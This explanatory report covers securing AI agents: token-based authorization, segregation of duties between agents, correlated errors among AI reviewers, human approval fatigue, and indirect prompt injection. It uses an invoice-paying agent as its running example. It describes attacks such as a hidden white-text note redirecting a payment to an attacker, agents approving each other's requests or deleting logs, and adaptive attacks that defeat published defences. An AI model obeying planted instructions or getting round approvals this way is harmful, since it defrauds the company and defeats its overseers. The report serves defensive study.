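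NIST has made more progress on supporting material. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The August blog post covered bad habits such as credential sharing, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. The concept paper's main goal, a practice guide with an example system built in NCCoE's laboratories, will take longer. Until the guide is published, companies have most of the component standards but have to work out for themselves how to combine them.

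### How attackers exploit a stored "allow"

Checking every request adds a delay, and work stops if the decision point goes down. Engineers therefore often store a decision and reuse it. The six agencies' example of a customer-support agent shows how an attacker can exploit a reused decision.

The agent sorts tickets and looks up customers' accounts with internal tools. The company adds a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker who later compromises that component can use the agent's stored access decisions to reach sensitive account-management functions that should require a new check each time. Because the company has not isolated this agent from other agents, the attacker moves on to those for billing and refunds, reads data and manipulates payments.

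How long the system keeps a decision determines how long a withdrawn permission continues to work. Suppose the payment interface stores each "allow" for ten minutes, and the invoice agent goes wrong while making a payment of $10,000 every 30 seconds. Even if the company revokes its permission at once, up to

(10 × 60 ÷ 30) × $10,000 = $200,000

could still leave the account. If the system stores the decision at start-up with no expiry, the loss can continue until someone restarts the system or the money runs out.

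A new check helps only if the decision point has information showing that something has changed. In the support-ticket case, it could refuse the request if the scheduling component failed an integrity test, or if the rules required an open ticket from the customer whose account the agent was trying to change and there was none. If it could check only whether the agent and the component were on the approved list, it would allow every request. The company would then have to rely on keeping the support agent separate from the billing and refund agents, which could contain the attack even if every decision about the support agent was wrong.

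### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need a stolen token or an outdated decision if a privileged program will act on the attacker's behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described such a case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company that sold computer time had a compiler, a program that translates users' code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was allowed to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output.

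One user gave the compiler the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to access. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had the company's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write the user's output. The operating system did not check which authority the compiler was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference to a resource that includes permission to use it. To have output written to a file, a user would have to hold a capability for that file and pass it to the compiler.

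Tokens that let an agent act on a user's behalf apply a similar remedy. They tie the agent's authority to the person who made the request. Let *U* be the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take, and *T* the set the task token covers. The decision point should then allow only

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

that is, actions in all three sets. Dana may be able to open payroll records, but the invoice agent can't open them for her, because they are not in *A* or *T*.

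The six agencies give an example of harm this rule would prevent. A company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access to almost every file. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow this. Under the rule, the request would fail because the employee has no permission to delete logs.

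When one agent passes work to another, each should receive no more authority than the one before it:

*E*₁ ⊇ *E*₂ ⊇ *E*₃ ...

This is hard to enforce if information about the original requester gets lost. The OpenID Foundation describes a request that passes from a person to a personal agent, to a specialised agent, and then to an external service's agent. The final service may see only the last of these. Transaction Tokens, an emerging extension of OAuth, are meant to carry the original context along the whole chain.

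Shared agents are harder to fit into this scheme. The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent works for a chat channel of twelve people with different levels of access. If the agent may do only what every member may do, adding an intern to the channel could make it nearly useless. If it may do anything any member may do, the intern can use it to read the finance director's files, which makes the agent a confused deputy again. OAuth is designed for a single person to grant access, so current frameworks can't express either rule.

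### Valid tokens and the reason for a request

Checking the user's permissions stops an attacker who has fewer permissions than the agent and has to make the request in their own name. But a dishonest supplier doesn't have to make a request. Suppose one sends an invoice for a real order that it never delivered, with a note that the warehouse has confirmed delivery. The model treats the note as true and requests the payment as part of Dana's task.

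| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is this the invoice agent? | Yes |
| Is it acting for Dana, within her task? | Yes |
| May Dana and the agent both pay this supplier? | Yes |
| Does the amount match the purchase order? | Yes |
| Is the payment token current and unused? | Yes |

The decision point allows the payment, and all of its checks return the correct result. Nobody stole a credential, and repeating the checks or shortening token lifetimes would not stop the payment. SP 800-207 warned of a related problem in 2020, in which an attacker who could interact with a software agent might trick it into doing something the attacker had no permission to do.

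Hardy's remedy is difficult to apply to the invoice agent. The compiler's programmers knew which file name came from the user, so they could have used the user's authority for that file and the company's for the statistics. But the agent's model receives Dana's instructions and the supplier's note in one stream of text and produces a single payment request, which doesn't show how much the note influenced it.

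*Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares knowing an agent's identity to knowing who is at the door, which does not settle whether to open it. A reader commenting on NIST's August post was concerned about what happens once an agent has access. The agent may switch tools, delegate work or find another route to its goal, and each authorisation can be valid even though the work has drifted from what the person intended.

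In zero trust, the decision point is supposed to use context, so a company could supply it with more. It might hold a payment if the supplier changed its bank account yesterday, or if the invoice is ten times the usual size. Such rules catch many ordinary frauds, but they would miss a payment for an undelivered order if the money goes to a familiar supplier's usual account and the amount is right.

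The company could also require a stated purpose for each payment. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, already let a program request access in much more detail than a traditional token allows. The usefulness of a stated purpose depends on who supplies it.

If the model supplies the purpose of the request, it might write "payment for delivered goods", which only repeats the supplier's lie in a new field. The six agencies recommend looking for discrepancies between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, but here the two agree.

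Dana could supply the purpose instead. The harness would record and sign her request before the agent read any email. This would follow the agencies' advice to apply cryptographic integrity checks to task definitions. The signature would prove that nobody had altered her instructions, but her request to pay this morning's invoices would still cover the false one. She could list each invoice and confirm each delivery herself, but then she would be doing much of the agent's job.

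Checking a fact that the purpose depends on is more reliable. The decision point could refuse any payment unless the warehouse system showed that the goods had arrived, provided that neither the agent nor the supplier could edit that record. Nobody would have to interpret the model's reasons, but the company would need to know in advance which fact matters and have a trustworthy record of it.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask commenters, "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" A standard format for intent would make stated purposes easier to record and compare, but the decision point would still need independent evidence to check them against. For an invoice, that evidence can be a delivery record. But if Dana asked the agent to keep the company's main suppliers happy and it paid one of them a month early, there would probably be no such record.

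## Segregation of duties between agents and people

When a company can't tell from its records whether a payment is right, it usually asks a second person to approve it. Accountants divided work this way long before computers. The classic account for computer systems is *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by the computer scientist David Clark and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. In their example, a purchase has four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising the payment. Someone who could do all four could make the company pay for goods that never came. If a different person does each step, fraud requires at least two people.

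Clark and Wilson also wanted software to enforce the division. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and no one who can change an entry may run the program it covers. In control AC-5 of its SP 800-53 catalogue, NIST similarly tells organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set access permissions to match. It adds that the staff who manage access should not also manage the audit logs.

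Segregation of duties assumes that the parties have separate interests and make mistakes independently. Separate interests mean that a dishonest clerk has to find a colleague willing to risk a job, and that colleague may report the clerk instead. A colleague who errs independently will probably notice a mistake the clerk missed. Neither assumption is fully true of people, who sometimes collude and often share habits, and two agents built on the same model may not satisfy either.

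### Roles and approvals in the six-agency guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies want developers to give agents separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't define these roles, but presumably the first plans and assigns work, the second gathers information and the third acts. Any authority that one role delegates to another should expire.

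The agencies recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions are high-stakes.

An experiment in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) supports keeping the approval decision away from the agent. Jing instructed three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 cases five times each. The models allowed 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as the approval.

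Two more of the agencies' rules stop agents from weakening the controls on them. Agents may not change their own privileges, and they should run where they cannot write to logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the system should hold the request until a person reviews it.

The rule on logs applies to the agencies' patching scenario, where an agent installing a security patch also deletes the firewall logs at a malicious employee's request. Checking the requester's own permissions would stop that employee, but not an administrator who is allowed to delete logs and wants to hide something. If the patching agent can't write to logs, the request fails no matter who makes it. The company would then assign log maintenance to another agent and have a second administrator review each deletion.

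### Splitting the invoice agent

So far the invoice agent has read each invoice, decided whether it was valid and requested the payment. A company could divide this work among three agents with separate credentials:

| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read suppliers' emails and fill in a form with the supplier, invoice number and amount | Approve or pay |
| Approver | Compare the form with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record | Read the emails, edit records or pay |
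| Payer | Submit approved payments | Read the emails, approve, or change the payee or amount |

When the $6,200 invoice arrives, the reader fills in the form. The approver finds a matching order and delivery, and signs an approval for $6,200 to that supplier. The payer sends the approval to the payment interface, which verifies the signature, pays and marks the approval as used. A supplier who plants an instruction in an email now reaches only the reader, which can submit a false form but can't pay anyone.

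Dividing payment and approval between two agents works only if the payment interface blocks payments that lack an approval. *AuthorityLens* (2026) distinguishes *authority separation*, in which several agents must act together, from *authority replication*, in which a new agent independently holds the same power as an existing one. If the approver also had permission to pay, either agent could empty the company's account alone. Adding agents is therefore no evidence of segregation, and a tester has to check what each agent can achieve by itself. *AuthorityLens* reports that OpenAI's Codex could achieve 53% of the outcomes studied by itself when it needed approvals and 100% in its "Full Access" mode, although the outcomes were essentially the same in both cases.

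Each approval also has to be for a single, exact action. An early version of Jing's system approved a description of what the agent intended, so an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and run it. A later version checked the contents but let agents reuse old approvals, so it blocked only 77.8% of the attacks in that category. Making each approval valid only once raised this to 100%. In the invoice system, a reusable approval would let the payer send $6,200 repeatedly.

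*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies similar rules to programs. The agent that builds a program cannot run it. A second agent runs the approved version, which it identifies by its hash and cannot change. Agents can grant permissions to sub-agents but never to themselves.

Jing tested a system that divides the work between a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and adds a sandbox. Across 313 test cases, this design cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Without the sandbox, attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, so the division of roles accounts for only part of the reduction.

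Jing did not test collusion between agents, where the assumption of separate interests matters. He quotes an industry analysis, according to which people cannot approve their own requests but agents can, "by routing through each other". A compromised agent doesn't have to bribe the others to collude. Anthropic warns in its comments to NIST that such an agent can write them persuasive messages, because agents communicate in natural language. An agent is also likely to trust a report from its own sub-agent more than raw outside data. The reader's form should therefore have fixed fields and no space for comments.

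### How much a second checker helps

Suppose two agents check every invoice, and the company pays only if both approve. Each agent misses a bad invoice with probability *p*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always miss the same invoices. The first term is the chance of two separate mistakes coinciding, and the second is the covariance, which adds the mistakes they share. With *p* = 0.05:

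- Independent errors: 0.05² = 0.25%
- Correlation of 0.5: 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.6%

The second checker reduces missed invoices by a factor of 20 in the independent case but only by about half in the correlated case. If the company receives 40 bad invoices a year, a single checker misses two a year, two independent checkers miss one every ten years, and two correlated checkers miss about one a year.

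### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured these correlations mostly in language models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers when the right choice was known. They first tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between errors was 0.21 over 1,133 pairs of answers.

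In a test on 400 pairs, three AI judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were correct about 92% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the study took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

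A standard formula converts this correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Applying these correlations to the two invoice checkers gives a rough idea of what they could cost, although comparing answers and classifying sentences are very different from checking invoices:

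| Models tested | Error correlation | Both miss a bad invoice, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 1.2% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 2.9% |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers hundreds of models, reports that more accurate models have more correlated errors. When models make the same mistake, their agreement can look like confirmation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

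#### Two agents on one model

The evidence is mixed on whether two agents built on one model share more errors than agents built on different models. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But when they gave one model two styles of prompt, the errors were less correlated than those of different models on one dataset and more correlated on another.

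Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this more directly. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus. Song also could not fully verify his records of the same-model reviews.

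Buying models from two suppliers isn't enough to give a company independent checkers. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between leading models from the same company (0.40). The correlation was much lower between leading models and small open-weight ones (0.07).

That makes a weak second checker more useful than its error rate suggests. In that study, leading models were wrong 11% of the time on average, and small ones 34%. On those averages, two leading models would both be wrong in about 5.5% of cases, compared with about 4.8% for a leading model paired with a small one. The small model would also raise many false alarms, which people would have to handle.

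All of this assumes that each checker is reasonably good. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a test in which ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code written by AI agents, half of them wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict reviewers rejected 41–58% of the correct code. If a company's checkers perform like this on invoices, a 5% miss rate is far too low an estimate.

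### Making the second check different

People working separately also make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 programs, written separately by students to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this to AI agents: if one agent misunderstands a task and writes both the program and its tests, the tests will not catch the error. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the same misunderstanding, for example by reading the first agent's explanation.

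*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper that proposes hypotheses, argues that a reviewer who sees only the code can check it only against itself, and so needs a separate statement of what the code should do. For an invoice, the purchase order and delivery record serve this purpose. An approver that sees only the reader's form could confirm that the form looks sensible, but not that anyone ordered the goods.

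The company could also replace the approver with conventional software, as Jing did for the policy gate. A warehouse record of a delivery that never happened could still cause both the reader and the software to fail, but they would rarely fail for the same reason. Invoices that fit no rule would go to a person.

### How closely people check an agent's requests

A person has separate interests from the agent and probably makes different mistakes, so people should be well suited to approving an agent's requests, as long as they read the requests before approving them.

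Most of the data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cited comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the rate at 97% in August. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe.

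Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By summer, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

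Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded in its comments to NIST that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". That may be true for code, which a user can watch as the agent writes it and then revert. The conclusion is less reassuring for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

Other uses of Anthropic's models appear to be more closely supervised. In a sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later.

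#### An experiment with dangerous commands

Anthropic also reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. During each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

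Anthropic compared the testers with its "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's counts imply the following results for each pair of decisions:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. If a person also had to approve each command, 110 of those would still have gone through. The classifier's errors and people's errors were almost independent (correlation about 0.09), as segregation of duties requires, but the second check added little because people approved nearly everything.

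Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. An accounts clerk who is accountable for missing money might read more carefully, but the decline over a session would probably affect clerks too.

### Fewer and better-described approvals

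Reducing the number of prompts should help, but even early in a session the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so the prompts also have to be easier to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of them probably wanted a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they caught, but it suggests that people read plans. Anthropic recommends reviewing plans as well as single actions and flagging actions that are hard to undo, but notes that plans have to be short enough to read.

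OpenAI recommends telling the reviewer what the action would do, which resource it would affect and where any data or money would go, not just the name of a familiar service. The six agencies want organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so that people review the ones where an error would do the most harm.

A second model can handle routine approval requests. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide. In earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said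 as consent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

In the invoice system, software could release payments that match an order and a delivery. A person would review only those with a new supplier, a changed bank account or no delivery on record. If these make up 5% of the 4,000 invoices a year, that is about four reviews a week. The reviewer should be someone other than Dana, the clerk who asked the agent to pay the invoices, because she would otherwise be approving her own request.

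An approval prompt that reads "Allow the payment tool?" gives the approver almost nothing to check. A better prompt would read "Pay $6,200 to a bank account added yesterday? There is no record of a delivery." Conventional software should write this text from the company's own records, because the agent might repeat false information from a supplier.

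## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

A supplier's email can contain instructions to the agent as well as false information. Suppose an attacker sends the invoice agent what looks like an ordinary invoice for $6,200. The attacker has added a note below the total, in white text on a white background, instructing the agent to pay a different bank account. Dana would not see the note if she opened the email, but the harness copies all of the text into the agent's context. If the model follows the note, it requests a payment to the attacker.

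In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts malicious instructions in data the agent reads, whereas in direct injection the person using the system types them. For example, an attacker without a password can send an invoice containing instructions to the address a company uses for supplier invoices. If the agent follows them, it becomes a confused deputy, using its own valid credentials to carry out the attacker's request. Attackers can steal data in the same way. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose data without any action by the user. Instructions can also reach an agent through its stored memory of earlier sessions or through messages from other agents.

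### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases, many of which take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a program looks up a supplier by pasting the name from an invoice into an SQL command. An attacker could submit an invoice with a supplier name that contains a quotation mark followed by another command. The database would treat the quotation mark as the end of the name and might run the rest as a command.

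Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name belongs, and sends the name separately. The database works out the structure of the command without the name, so it can only treat the name as something to search for.

Language models have no equivalent, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025. A model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token. The harness can add markers to show where the supplier's email begins and ends, but the markers are also tokens. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions between the markers, but it can't guarantee that the model won't.

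David C, a technical director at the NCSC, therefore thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises developers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent can, and to limit the agent's actions with software that doesn't rely on a model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

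He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, once the invoice agent had opened a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier could do, so it could not pay invoices. The rule is safe, but a company that followed it would have to redesign the agent.

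### How often the attacks succeed

In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early government test of agent hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. CAISI tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the models most resistant to these attacks. It used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues later tested Progent.

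The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the benchmark's office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system. The 11% figure mostly showed that the model could resist attacks that were already public.

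Large competitions test a wider range of attacks because many people invent them at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one with almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and 22 models. On average, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. With a selected set of attacks, success rates approached 100% for most models within ten queries.

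*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of this. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

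Attacks succeeded at least once against even the most robust model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, so an attacker can develop an attack against a strong model and reuse it on others. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a commentary on the same results, notes that more capable models were not consistently more robust.

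These percentages don't measure the chance that a real email will hijack an agent. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew which tool call they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the organisers' scoring lowered the rate, because they counted exploratory attempts in the total and usually counted an attack as a failure if it caused harm without hiding it.

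More recent figures come from AI companies' own tests. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI updated its results for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. Cross reports an October figure from OpenAI showing that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks, which means 2.87% succeeded.

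| Model | Date in 2026 | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent without safeguards | May | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser agent with safeguards | May | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 2.87% |

The companies used different attacks and settings, so the table doesn't show whose model is safer. The setting can matter more than the model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat also reports, all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded.

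Attacks still succeed against newer models. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in simulated business tasks.

### Why a low success rate is not enough

An attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

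1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% |

Repeated attempts against one agent are not fully independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain. But attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded by the 200th attempt only 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. CAISI similarly found that repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, when independence would predict nearly 100%. Some malicious tasks are much harder to trigger than others, and repetition helps less with those.

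The formula also leaves out the attacker's ability to learn. An attacker who sees which emails fail can improve the next one. An attacker who writes to a hundred companies reaches a hundred agents with different instructions and tools. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, including the most robust.

A low attack success rate still protects against careless attackers and gives the company more time to notice failed attempts. But one successful attack may be enough to steal $10,000 from the invoice agent's account, so the company can't rely on 99% resistance as it would on a payment limit that the interface always enforces.

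### Training models to rank instructions by source

One way to lower the rate is to train a model to prioritize instructions by their source. In an instruction hierarchy, the developer's standing instructions rank above the user's, and text from a tool ranks lowest. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, such as an email that contradicts the user's request, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked instruction.

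Ranking instructions appears to work much better against direct attacks than indirect ones. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override the hierarchy. The 2.87% failure rate for indirect attacks is almost 300 times as high. A likely reason is that an agent can't simply ignore low-ranked text. An emailed invoice legitimately specifies how much to pay and by when, so the model has to accept some of the email's requests and reject the rest. Ranking also doesn't help against false statements, such as a note that the warehouse has confirmed delivery, because they aren't instructions.

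Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used adaptive attacks, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. These five are meant to stop prompt injection:

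| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice with different requests and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

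AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, which many criminals lack. But they also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated attack.

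Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of trained defences by comparison with image models, where training on a fixed collection of adversarial images gave little protection but generating new ones during training helped. OpenAI's approach is now closer to generating new attacks during training. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses so that the company can fix them before a wider release. This may explain part of the low rates for recent OpenAI models, but a model that has learned to resist one attacker may still fail against another.

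### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is the classical control that best fits this problem. Software labels each piece of data by its source or sensitivity, and rules limit where the data may go and what it may influence, so nobody has to recognise an attack. Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how it applies to agents.

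A lattice is an ordering of labels in which any two have a combined label, called their join and written ⊔. If a program produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

For integrity, the labels can be "trusted" and "untrusted", and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read the data, and when two pieces of data are combined, only people on both lists may read the result. For example, if Dana and the warehouse manager may read a purchase order, and Dana and the finance director may read a price list, then only Dana may read a summary of both. This rule is one answer to the question Booth, Fisher and colleagues raised about agents that combine data from several sources.

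Before each tool call, the software applies rules such as these:

- **Trusted action:** The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.
- **Permitted flow:** The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The permitted-flow rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. A planted instruction could still make the agent send Dana an email she didn't want, but it couldn't make the agent send a supplier's prices to a competitor.

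The trusted-action rule is harder to use with a language model, because software can't tell exactly which parts of the context influenced the output. A cautious system therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. One email from a supplier then makes every later request untrusted, and the invoice agent can't pay anyone. To avoid this, newer designs hide untrusted text from the model that chooses the actions.

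### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted data. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose Dana asks the agent to pay this morning's invoice from a particular supplier. A system designed like CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives Dana's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the order number, looks up the purchase order and pays the amount on it.
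2. The harness runs the program. It stores the email in a variable, a named container that the program can pass to other steps without showing the contents to the planning model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an order number. The harness stores this in another variable.
4. The harness uses the number to look up the order.
5. Before the payment, conventional software checks the request against the company's policy, which might require that the order is open and belongs to the supplier Dana named.

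The hidden note reaches only the quarantined model, which can't make a payment or add a step to the program. At worst, the model returns the wrong order number. If the supplier has another open order, the agent might then pay for goods that haven't arrived, so the policy still has to check the delivery record.

This division resembles the one between the reader and the payer in the three-agent invoice system, but its main limitation is that it also fixes the sequence of steps in advance. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return during the task. If the email turns out to be a request to change the delivery date, the agent can't change its plan to handle the request.

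### FIDES: planning with labels

FIDES, a Microsoft design that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the model plan as it goes. For the same invoice, the steps could be:

1. The harness labels Dana's request as trusted, and the model's context starts with the same label.
2. The model requests the email. The harness labels each field of the result separately. The time of arrival may be trusted, while the text of the message is not.
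3. The harness shows the model the trusted fields and puts the untrusted text in a variable. The model sees only the variable's name, so its context remains trusted.
4. The model chooses what to do next. It can pass the variable to a tool, ask an isolated model to extract something from it, or open it. If it opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the harness checks the labels and refuses any call that breaks the policy.

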